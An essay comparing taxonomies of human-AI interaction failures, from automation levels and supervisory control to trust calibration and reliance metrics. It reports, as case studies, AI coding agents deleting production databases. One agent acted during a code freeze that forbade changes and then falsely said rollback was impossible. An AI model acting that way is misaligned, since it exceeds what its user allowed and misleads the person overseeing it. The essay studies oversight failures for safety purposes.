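# Comparing taxonomies of human-AI interaction failures

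## What the schemes classify and how to judge them

Human-AI interaction failures are breakdowns in work that a person shares with an automated or AI system. For example, a pilot loses track of what the autopilot is doing, or a lawyer files a brief citing a case that a chatbot invented. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, first classified such failures in aircraft, power stations and chemical plants. Newer schemes cover chatbots and AI agents, which are systems that take several steps on their own toward a user's goal. Each scheme is a taxonomy, which sorts cases into named categories by stated criteria. The taxonomies come from separate research traditions, and the same event can have a different name in each.

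In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. That night the agent deleted the database of another of his sites, a course platform holding two and a half years of students' work. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026) is Grigorev's account of what happened. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what exists. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the account as empty and began to build everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and told the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile he fetched the old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old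 one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice. When the agent said it would run "terraform destroy" as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates, he thought this was logical and let it proceed. The command deleted the database and its automatic snapshots. AWS staff found a copy that did not show in his console and restored it 24 hours later.

Researchers in five traditions would file this differently. Those who study levels of automation, the ordered scale of how a task divides between person and machine, locate failure in the division of work: the agent chose the command and ran it, and Grigorev had only the chance to object. Trust researchers locate it in the decision to rely. For them he over-relied, meaning that he accepted output that was wrong, and he uses the same word himself. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, adds his view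 that letting the agent make and execute changes end to end had removed the safety checks. (He had also under-relied. The agent had advised him to keep the two sites' infrastructure separate, and he overruled it to save five or ten dollars a month.)

Specialists in situation awareness would look at what he perceived and understood. He missed the swapped file, so he misunderstood what "destroy" would delete. Researchers who catalogue how automation goes wrong would point to the overwritten state file, after which Terraform deleted exactly what was on its list. Researchers building the newest schemes look for recurring breakdowns between person and system in records of chatbot conversations and agent incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines categories drawn from 695 incidents. This case would fit at least two of them, "limited visibility" (users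 cannot tell what the agent is doing or has done) and "failure goes undetected".

These readings are compatible, but they suggest different fixes. After the incident, Grigorev stopped letting agents execute commands, moved the state file to shared storage, switched on deletion protection and set up backups outside Terraform. Reviewing every command by hand is the natural fix for over-reliance, but he had seen this command before it ran and thought it sensible. Deletion protection would have hindered the command regardless of what he believed.

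### The supervisor's position

Human factors researchers call Grigorev's role supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, gives a strict and a broad definition. In the strict sense, a person sets the initial conditions for a computer, adjusts it now and then and receives information from it, while the computer "closes the loop" by sensing the effects of its own actions and responding to them. In the broad sense, the computer need only condense data for the person or turn a general command into detailed actions, even with no immediate feedback. A coding agent meets the strict definition because it runs a command, reads the error message and tries another. Claude Code went from deleting single items to "terraform destroy" in this way.

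The term comes from an analogy with human staff, where a supervisor gives general directives and subordinates work out the details and report back in summary. The supervisor therefore cannot follow everything at once. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the work as a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn for next time. The supervisor makes small adjustments while monitoring, gives new instructions after intervening, and gradually applies what they learn to later plans. Grigorev intervened when he stopped the first run. He was monitoring when he later read the agent's announcement, but did not intervene.

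*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a supervision cycle drawn up for power plants and aircraft also describes people who supervise coding agents. The researchers watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own tasks for about 40 minutes each, then had them draw their way of working as a diagram. The developers kept most of the cycle, but they merged the first instruction into planning, since the agent could act on the plan as written, and made checking finished work a separate stage called "Review". They also insisted on a stage called "Wait", in which the agent runs while they attend to something else, such as planning another task or YouTube. The researchers had shown them the original cycle first, so some of the resemblance may come from the method. The developers' changes to the cycle, including "Wait", are better evidence. These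 changes also matter for safety, because a review after the agent has finished can catch bad code but comes too late to prevent an irreversible deletion.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that a supervisor of this kind has a nearly impossible job. Designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, then leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators must also monitor the system and take over from it. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice and an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. Monitoring is difficult because, according to laboratory studies of vigilance, even motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.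 An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. And if a computer is used because it can decide faster and consider more factors than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions in real time.

The irony of automation is that a more advanced system may depend more on the person's contribution, while automation takes away the practice and knowledge the person needs to make it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

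Her paper is a short argument based on studies of process operators and of attention, and it does not measure how fast readiness declines. Later writers have mostly added cases. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review with case studies from three domains, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. It added one from cloud computing, where cheap resources can lead to less dependable systems when developers bypass company procedures. In a position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents, which are usually overseen by the same user who wants the job finished. They argue that these users approve so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve.

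Grigorev's case only partly fits the irony of automation. He lacked the continuously updated picture of the process that Bainbridge describes. But nothing in his account suggests that his skills had faded, and hours of smooth running had not dulled his attention, since he had caught a serious error that same evening. "The irony of automation" covers several distinct ways to fail, and a useful scheme has to separate them.

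### Units, causes and advice

A scheme's unit of classification is the kind of thing it sorts, such as an error, a mechanism, a reliance decision, a conversation, an incident or a harm. Wang and colleagues put the choice of unit first among the requirements for their taxonomy. A second deletion shows why this choice matters. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database that belonged to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin and held data on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) reported that the system was under a freeze meant to prevent changes, and that the agent later wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back.

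Lemkin's case and Grigorev's belong together in a taxonomy of harms, since both men lost production data and later got it back, but not in a taxonomy of user decisions, since Grigorev allowed the command and Lemkin had forbidden such commands. Counts also depend on the unit being classified, since Lemkin's case is one incident but includes at least two errors, the deletion and the false report about recovery. Totals from two schemes with different units are therefore not comparable until someone recodes the cases.

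A taxonomy also differs from a causal model and from a design guideline, although the same paper may contain all three. Undetected faults illustrate the difference. Bainbridge remarks that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until the drift is beyond control. That is a causal claim, which an experimenter could test by varying how much the controller compensates and timing how long operators take to notice the fault. She also advises that automatic systems should fail obviously. This is a guideline, to be judged by whether designers who follow it get fewer or milder accidents. "Failure goes undetected", in the taxonomy of Wang and colleagues, is a category, and a coder can assign a case to it without deciding what caused the case.

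Sheridan and Hennessy made a similar distinction when they asked researchers for models that yield testable predictions and, separately, for principles and checklists that designers can use. In practice the kinds mix. Wang and colleagues, for example, took the stages of their taxonomy from a set of design guidelines. People who catalogue automation failures disagree about whether a taxonomy should explain anything, but a scheme that only classifies failures can still be good if it classifies them well.

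### Three tests and a precondition

Coverage is the share of relevant failures that a scheme can place in an informative category, not just "other". Deciding which failures are relevant is hard, because someone has to list them without relying on the scheme. Wang and colleagues partly checked coverage by sampling 280 records that their search had passed over. They found 23 that belonged in the study, and all 23 fit existing categories. That is encouraging, but with so few cases, up to about 12 percent of the missed incidents could still need a new category, at 95 percent confidence. The records also came from the same two public repositories, which list reported harms and controversies. If Grigorev had stopped for the night after cancelling the first run, his case would probably appear in neither.

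Overlap is the extent to which two schemes draw the same distinctions under different names. Coding the same cases under both schemes shows how much they overlap. If nearly every case of over-reliance were also a case of lost situation awareness, and vice versa, the second label would add little to the first. Comparing names is unreliable because two schemes can also use the same word for different things.

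A category is predictively useful if knowing that a case belongs to it, or knowing the conditions that define it, improves forecasts of failure or the choice of remedy. Many categories fail this test because they depend on the outcome and so can't be used to forecast it. Over-reliance, for example, means accepting output that is wrong. If "terraform destroy" had removed only the duplicates, Grigorev's decision to let it run would have counted as well-placed reliance, even though it was based on the same knowledge. A measure taken beforehand, such as how often a user approves commands without reading them, might help forecast the outcome.

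A scheme can do well on one test and badly on another. A scheme with only two categories, "the person erred" and "the machine erred", would cover almost any failure, but it would not have helped Grigorev choose between backups and manual review. A scheme for the first minute after an autopilot disconnects might predict events within that minute very well but not cover chatbot users at all. Two schemes might both predict well but overlap so much that one is unnecessary. Coverage and prediction also conflict somewhat, because each category added for stray cases leaves fewer cases in the others, and forecasts based on a handful of cases are unreliable.

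All of this presupposes that different people put the same case in the same category. If they do not, the results depend on who did the coding. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because two coders who both favour a common category will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into A or B:

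| | Coder 2: A | Coder 2: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: A | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Coder 1: B | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 90 of the 100 incidents, so p_o is 0.90. Each chooses A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent, so chance alone would give an agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If the coders had used A and B equally often, the same 90 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. The low kappa reflects weak agreement on B. At least one coder chose B for 15 incidents, but both chose it for only five. If B is the rare and catastrophic kind of failure, 90 percent agreement hides how poorly the coders recognise it.

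Wang and colleagues report kappas between 0.74 and 0.93 for their failure modes, based on 139 incidents that two of them coded independently. These are good figures, but the coders had helped write the categories and had revised them through more than sixteen rounds, so they shared knowledge that a newcomer with the codebook would lack. Some modes are also rare. "Limited visibility" applies to 38 of the 695 incidents, or about eight in a sample of 139, so one or two disagreements would change its kappa considerably.

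## Levels of automation

The level of automation ranges from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. A designer or user sets this level before the work starts, whereas a coder can assign a failure mode such as "limited visibility" only after something has gone wrong.

The best argument for classifying by level is that the level can be known in advance. For example, anyone with access can look up whether an agent needs permission to delete a database. Designers can also change that setting if evidence shows that failures get worse at a certain level. Because the levels are ordered, researchers can ask whether more automation brings more of a given problem. Regulators can use the levels too. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' AI agents by risk, cites the levels of driving automation as proof that such a scale can serve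 as a basis for rules and industry practice.

Designers had traditionally given each task wholly to the person or wholly to the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) describes how researchers then proposed intermediate levels to keep operators involved. The researchers hoped this would ease the out-of-the-loop problem, the difficulty of detecting trouble and taking over after a period of passive monitoring. An article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary similarly treats the long argument over whether pilots and air traffic controllers should stay "in the loop" as an argument about which level to use.

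### The ten levels

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. Divers were reaching their depth limits and nobody could yet build a robot that worked alone, so engineers needed a vocabulary for systems between the two. The table paraphrases the 2000 version by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which most later writers use. The right-hand column adds a failure that each level makes possible, since the scale itself lists none.

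| Level | What the computer does | A failure this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The person errs and nothing checks the work |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The set lacks the right option |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The computer discards the right option |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The person follows a bad suggestion |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The person approves without checking |
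| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The person misses the deadline |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The person learns of the error too late |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The person does not know to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The computer leaves out something the person needed |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nobody can step in |

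When Grigorev let "terraform destroy" proceed, he was at level 5 if the agent needed his approval to run it, or level 6 if the agent would run it unless he objected. He moved to level 4 when he later stopped letting agents execute commands.

The scale uses one number to measure several things. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, levels 5 and 6 in the kind of consent the computer needs, and levels 7 to 9 in what the person is told afterwards. A computer at level 9 does no more of the task than one at level 7 and differs only in reporting less.

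Almost any incident can be assigned a level, but the level describes the conditions in which the failure happened, not what went wrong. Most commands that people approve at level 5 do no harm, so an incident report that recorded only "level 5" would not distinguish what happened to Grigorev from a harmless approval. Nor are kinds of failure specific to one level, since Wang and colleagues found every one of their agent failure modes at both low and high autonomy.

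The scale also assumes that a machine operates at the level its designer set. Jason Lemkin had imposed a code freeze when the Replit agent deleted his database. Under the freeze, the agent should have operated at level 4 at most, proposing changes without making them, but it acted at level 7 or above. Someone classifying the incident has to choose between the level Lemkin set and the level at which the agent acted, but the difference between them is the most informative fact about the case.

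### Four stages and the degree of automation

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens pointed out that the ten levels mostly concern decisions, while machines also gather information, interpret it and act. They divided automation into four stages, each with its own level, that roughly match the steps of human information processing.

A hospital system might monitor a patient after surgery in four stages. In the first, information acquisition, it flags abnormal signs such as falling blood pressure and a fast pulse. In the second, information analysis, it combines the signs into a diagnosis, say internal bleeding. In the third, decision and action selection, it recommends a treatment. In the last, action implementation, an infusion pump delivers it.

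The hospital can set these levels almost independently. It might let the system diagnose alone and leave the treatment to a physician, or have the physician diagnose and the system choose the treatment. If the system diagnoses bleeding when the patient has an infection, a physician who chooses the treatment has a chance to notice the error, but nobody does if the diagnosis goes straight to the pump. A monitor that shows only readings outside set limits can hide a slow decline even from a physician who controls every later step.

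With four levels instead of one, it is no longer obvious which of two systems is more automated. Researchers who need to rank systems use the degree of automation, an ordinal measure that combines stages and levels. It rests on three postulates, all of which hold other things equal:

1. A higher level within a stage is more automation.
2. Automation of a later stage is more automation.
3. A combination of higher levels and more automated stages is therefore also more automation.

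These postulates rank many pairs of systems but not all of them. Suppose four hospital systems each automate a single stage:

| | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Information analysis (earlier stage) | W: lists possible diagnoses | X: settles on one diagnosis |
| Action selection (later stage) | Y: lists possible treatments | Z: settles on one treatment |

Automation increases to the right and downward, so W has the least and Z the most. Y is below and to the left of X, which means it has a later stage but a lower level of automation. The postulates do not specify how much stage and level should each count, so they do not determine whether X or Y is more automated.

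A numerical score would not solve this. Suppose a system's score is its level plus w times its stage, where w is the number of levels that one stage is worth. If a low level counts as 1 and a high level as 3, then X, with a high level at stage 2, scores 3 + 2w, and Y, with a low level at stage 3, scores 1 + 3w. Y scores higher if w is more than 2. But if a high level counts as 2, Y scores higher if w is more than 1. Both sets of numbers keep the levels in the same order, so we can't use the order to choose between them. We would need to measure stages and levels in common units, which nobody has done.

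Experimenters can avoid the problem by choosing which systems to compare, and none of the 18 experiments in the main meta-analysis on degree of automation compared an X with a Y. People buying software cannot always avoid it, because they may have to choose between, for example, a coding tool that gives a single cause for a bug (an X) and one that lists three possible fixes (a Y).

### Scales for AI agents

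Researchers have since adapted the idea for AI agents, usually with five or six levels. Some versions link explicitly to the original. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), for instance, maps each of its five levels to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Other versions start from a different question.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines its levels by the user's role. It illustrates each level with the same model, the same tools and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

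At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and opens the sources while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who agrees on a plan with the agent, divides the work with it, and can take over any of its tasks. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's preferences and expertise, and the user can pause it or request changes, though perhaps not take over directly. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs a password or sign-off on a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read a log and switch the agent off in an emergency.

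Feng and colleagues identify open design problems at each level, several of which could lead to failures. Approvers may start to rubber-stamp requests. A level 4 agent may also misjudge which actions are consequential enough to need approval. At level 5, small errors can compound over many steps because nobody corrects them.

They argue mainly that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent can do. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. They therefore propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent will operate in a given environment.

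The test they suggest for this does not fit the claim well. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then gradually adds user involvement until the agent passes a set of tasks. The amount of help it needed determines its level. An incompetent agent that rarely asks for anything would need a lot of help to pass, so it could receive a low autonomy rating even though it is the agent one would least want to leave unsupervised. For oversight, the relevant measure is how much the agent does without asking, which the evaluator could count directly. *TrustX ARC* adopts the five roles without this test and asks for stricter governance as the level rises.

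*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the six levels of driving automation to AI agents. At A.0, the system can act only as its principal (the person or system directing it) dictates. At A.1, it performs a single task; at A.2, a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control; at A.3, most tasks, with input on critical questions; and at A.4, all tasks in certain circumstances. At A.5, it performs all tasks without oversight.

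They do not expect this scale to describe risk fully. Efficacy, their name for an agent's power to affect its surroundings, has a separate scale that combines how much the agent can change with where it operates. An agent with constrained powers in the physical world gets the same score, E.3, as one with intermediate powers that can affect the world only through human intermediaries. Goal complexity and generality also have their own scales. Separating these properties helps in a case like Grigorev's, where the same habit of quick approval would have done little damage if the agent had been working on a disposable copy.

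*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) classifies AI by its role, from "no AI" at level zero through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. It also gives example risks for each level, such as loss of users' skills at the tool level, over-trust at the consultant level and misalignment at the agent level. This makes its scale the closest to a taxonomy of harms, although many of the risks are not specific to their level. For example, people can over-trust an expert as easily as a consultant.

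The shared vocabulary is treacherous. At Feng's level 3 the user is the consultant and the AI does the work. At Morris's level 2 the AI is the consultant and waits for the user to call on it. Feng's unsupervised calculator shows that the scales can also disagree about order:

| Scale | What increases | Where the unsupervised calculator falls |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | The computer's freedom to choose, act and stay silent | High, since it acts without asking |
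| Feng and colleagues | The work the agent does without involving its user | High |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The share of tasks and circumstances the system handles alone | A.1, since it performs one task |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's share in directing the work | Low, since it is a tool |

A rule requiring an audit for "high-autonomy" systems would therefore cover the calculator under only two of these four scales.

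Another difficulty with user roles is that users do not always know which role they have. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test agents, describes a study in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over. A designer may build a level 2 agent for a user who behaves like an observer.

### Objections and replies

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argued that automation changes the work, creates new tasks for people and introduces new ways to fail. They criticized the lists that engineers had used since the 1950s to allocate work, headed "men are better at" and "machines are better at" (hence "MABA-MABA"). Such lists presuppose that a machine can take over a person's task and leave the rest of the work as it was. Dekker and Woods held that designers should ask how people and machines can coordinate,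 rather than how much to give the machine.

Evidence from coding agents supports their factual claims. Park and colleagues observed developers whose work had gained a "Wait" stage and a separate "Review" stage, neither of which was left over from the job they did before. A scale that only reassigns existing tasks between human and machine would miss both stages.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that Dekker and Woods had misdescribed their model. In their 2000 paper, they had already said that automation changes human activity instead of simply replacing it, and that it makes new demands on coordination. They had also told designers to judge a proposed level first by its effects on the operator, including workload, awareness and skill, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of errors. The reply successfully answers the charge that they believed in simple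 substitution, but it defends the scale less well. Designers consider what the operator now has to do when they evaluate a level, but the level itself doesn't specify it, so two systems at the same level can leave their operators with very different jobs.

The debate resumed in 2018 with criticism from a supporter of levels, David Kaber, who had run some of the main experiments on them. He conceded that results were inconsistent across experiments and that models of human information processing might not describe how operators behave in complex systems. He still wanted to keep levels because they were convenient, designers had nothing better, and finer-grained versions might predict more.

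Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), replied that the concept was already 65 years old. They doubted that more detail would rescue a concept that had predicted so poorly, and cited, among other evidence, their own simulator study with licensed nuclear operators. They also rightly rejected the argument that critics must supply a replacement first. Dropping a scale that gives designers false confidence about how operators will behave is an improvement even if nothing replaces it. But this counts only against using levels to predict, not against using them to describe what a system may do.

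Jamieson and Skraaning's reports from practice also suggest that levels describe automation poorly. Several airlines had written policies that defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy. They dropped these policies with experience, because pilots switch the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features on and off independently, and the resulting combinations don't form a hierarchy. The airlines then let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, where a speaker whose group had spent five or six meetings on levels asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes. The workshop response is weak evidence, but the airlines' experience is stronger because they had tried levels in operation and had reason to want them to work.

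One could give each feature its own scale, as the four stages already do in part. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipate this and object that with enough separate scales, every system would have a unique description and no general predictions would be possible. In the same debate, Endsley made a more modest defense of levels, treating them as one of several design choices, along with how detailed the operator's instructions must be and when control passes between operator and machine.

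*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) applied separate scales to AI agents. Three researchers read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, and scored each on five attributes: the actions it can take, its environment, how freely its agents interact, how often it consults a person, and how visible its workings are. GPT-Academic, one of the ten, illustrates the airlines' problem, because any single level for it would be misleading. It scored in the most autonomous class for actions, environment and interaction, but in the least autonomous class for consultation, because it always consults its user.

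Some parts of the scale were still hard to apply after it was split. Agreement among the three raters, measured by a version of kappa for more than two coders, was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions and 0.47 for visibility. It was 0.65 for consulting the user, but Cihon and colleagues were unsure what that attribute should measure. They ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval for every mouse click, and suggest that the answer depends on what the approvals are for. It must also depend on whether the user reads the requests. If constant requests make users less attentive, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, the agent that asks at every click would score as less autonomous even though its user checked almost nothing.

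## Trust calibration and reliance

Two people can work at the same level of automation even if one studies each of an agent's requests and the other approves them all unread. Trust and reliance researchers classify failures by what the person does with the output. They recognise under-reliance, which means rejecting correct output, as well as over-reliance.

This approach assumes very little about the machine. A navigator with a position display, a nurse with an alarm and a lawyer with a chatbot all have to decide whether to act on what the system gives them, so the same vocabulary covers all of them. It also counts the rejection of good output as a failure, which most other schemes miss. When a doctor dismisses a correct warning, the system has not malfunctioned, but the patient is still worse off. The approach also gives designers a better goal than acceptance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues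 (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that earlier research mostly tried to get people to follow more of a system's advice, often on the assumption that the advice was perfect.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes four ways people deal with automation. "Use" means operators voluntarily switch it on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglect of automation that would have helped. "Abuse" happens when designers automate a function, or managers introduce automation, without due regard for how it will affect people's performance.

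The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a standard example of misuse. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in, so the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) contrasts this with disuse in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

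Parasuraman and Riley blamed disuse largely on false alarms, which designers cause when they ignore how rare the hazard is. Suppose a hazard is present in 10 of every 10,000 checks, and an alarm catches all 10 but also sounds in 5 percent of the safe cases. It will sound about 510 times, and only about 2 percent of those alarms will be real. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will probably ignore real alarms too.

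*Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation* (2026), a summary of Parasuraman and Riley's paper, illustrates abuse with a transit railway whose policy of refusing manual control in bad weather contributed to a collision. Abuse is the only category in this scheme that classifies decisions by designers or managers, who may never operate the system themselves. It can also cause misuse and disuse, so one accident can belong in two categories. Later researchers who set out to measure reliance mostly dropped abuse.

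Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation. In AI policy, the word now usually refers to deliberate harm, such as using a chatbot to write malware, which need not involve overreliance.

### Trust as an attitude

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is the behavior that can follow. Trust leads to reliance through an intention to rely, and circumstances can interfere. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that it isn't worth the effort to set up.

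Reliance can also occur without trust. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Grigorev did the reverse when, to save a few dollars a month, he overruled his agent's advice about infrastructure. Nothing in his account suggests that he doubted it. A researcher who inferred distrust from his behaviour would have been wrong, and a campaign to raise his trust would not have changed his mind. (In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately, at 0.425, with how often they followed its recommendations.)

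Lee and See describe three aspects of the match between trust and a system's capabilities, including calibration and resolution. Calibration is whether the amount of trust is right. A user who expects a tool to be right 90 percent of the time overtrusts it if it is right only 60 percent of the time. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who expects 80 percent accuracy from one tool and 75 percent from another has poor resolution if the true figures are 95 and 60.

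Specificity is whether a person trusts the right part of a system at the right time. A lawyer who lets a chatbot tidy a paragraph but looks up every case it cites shows functional specificity. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust as conditions change. Grigorev's trust in his agent's cleanup should have fallen within minutes, once the agent had put the old state file back, but he did not notice the change.

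Good calibration on average is therefore not enough. Someone who correctly expects an AI to be right 80 percent of the time may still not know which 20 percent of its answers to reject. Schemmer and colleagues note that if the errors are random and undetectable, the best policy is to accept every answer when the AI is better on average than the person, and none when it is worse. But a person who follows this policy with a better AI accepts every wrong answer, and so has an over-reliance rate of 100 percent.

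### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers use both "complacency" and "automation bias" to explain over-reliance, but the terms describe different lapses. Complacency is a failure to monitor, in which a person stops checking a system that seems to be running well. Automation bias is a decision-making failure. The person treats the system's output as a substitute for looking at the evidence, which leads to errors of commission, such as following a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, such as missing a problem because no alarm sounded.

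The summary of Parasuraman and Riley describes a flight simulation that shows how complacency works. Participants who monitored the engines manually detected over 70 percent of malfunctions. When an automated system monitored the engines and participants also had other tasks, they caught a far smaller share of the malfunctions it missed. They caught nearly all of these when watching the automation was their only task, so they could detect the failures but missed them because their attention was on the other tasks. Detection was worst when the automation's reliability never varied.

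The grounding of the *Royal Majesty* looks like complacency, and a lawyer filing a brief that cites an invented case looks like automation bias. Omission errors are harder to classify. If a crew misses a fault that set off no alarm, someone classifying the error would need to know whether the crew never looked at the other instruments or looked and discounted what they saw. The distinction affects the remedy, because fewer competing tasks would help a crew that never looked but might do nothing for a crew that believed the computer over its own instruments.

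Complacency is also a poor way to classify people. Lee and See describe a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire to measure people's tendency toward complacency. When the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4 percent of its failures and low scorers detected 18.7 percent, the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but only as an idea to investigate.

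### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure uses a two-by-two table of whether the AI was right and whether the person accepted its answer. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A reviewer accepts 76 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 76 | 12 (over-reliance) |
| Reviewer rejects | 4 (under-reliance) | 8 |
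| Total | 80 | 20 |

The over-reliance rate is 12 out of 20 (60 percent), and the under-reliance rate is 4 out of 80 (5 percent). If every correct rejection leads to the right answer, as it does with yes-or-no questions, the team gets 76 + 8 = 84 right, four more than the AI alone. With more possible answers, the reviewer might reject a wrong answer and then choose another wrong one. If that happened in half of the eight cases, the team would get 80 right, the same as the AI alone.

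The reported error rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Of the 88 answers the reviewer accepted, 12 were wrong, or 14 percent. A company could report that figure while a critic reports 60 percent for the same review.

Schemmer and colleagues object that such a table does not show whether the AI influenced anyone, since a reviewer who accepts a right answer may have reached it independently. They therefore have people answer, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. They count only cases in which the first answer differs from the advice, because when the two match, they cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

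Suppose the reviewer above had answered first, and had agreed with the AI on 64 of its right answers and 4 of its wrong ones. That leaves 32 disagreements:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer switches to the AI's answer | 12 | 8 |
| Reviewer keeps the first answer | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 16 | 16 |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with right advice in which the person switches, here 12 out of 16, or 75 percent. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person does not switch, here 8 out of 16, or 50 percent. Ideally both would be 100 percent. Under-reliance rises from a seemingly negligible 5 percent to 25 percent, because the reviewer no longer gets credit for accepting answers they already had. Over-reliance falls from 60 to 50 percent.

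Reporting RAIR and RSR separately is useful because they can move in opposite directions, which a single score for "appropriate reliance" could hide. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared ways of explaining an AI's advice. When explanations included examples, participants followed more of the good advice (higher RAIR) than when explanations only listed the features behind the advice, but they resisted less of the bad advice (lower RSR) than when they had no explanation.

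Researchers have not agreed on names for the ways people respond to AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, lists the terms used in three approaches for each combination of a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer. When a person starts out wrong, gets right advice and switches, the three terms are "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance". The review found little research on whether these approaches are valid across domains.

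Langer and colleagues treat oversight as a signal detection problem, in which the overseer has to pick out the AI's errors. Signal detection theory separates a person's sensitivity, or how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from their response bias, or how readily they call an output wrong. The usual formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here d′ is sensitivity and c is response bias. H is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer rejects, F is the share of right outputs the reviewer rejects, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. In the first table, H is 8/20, or 0.40, and F is 4/80, or 0.05, so d′ is about 1.39 and c is about 0.95. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to reject.

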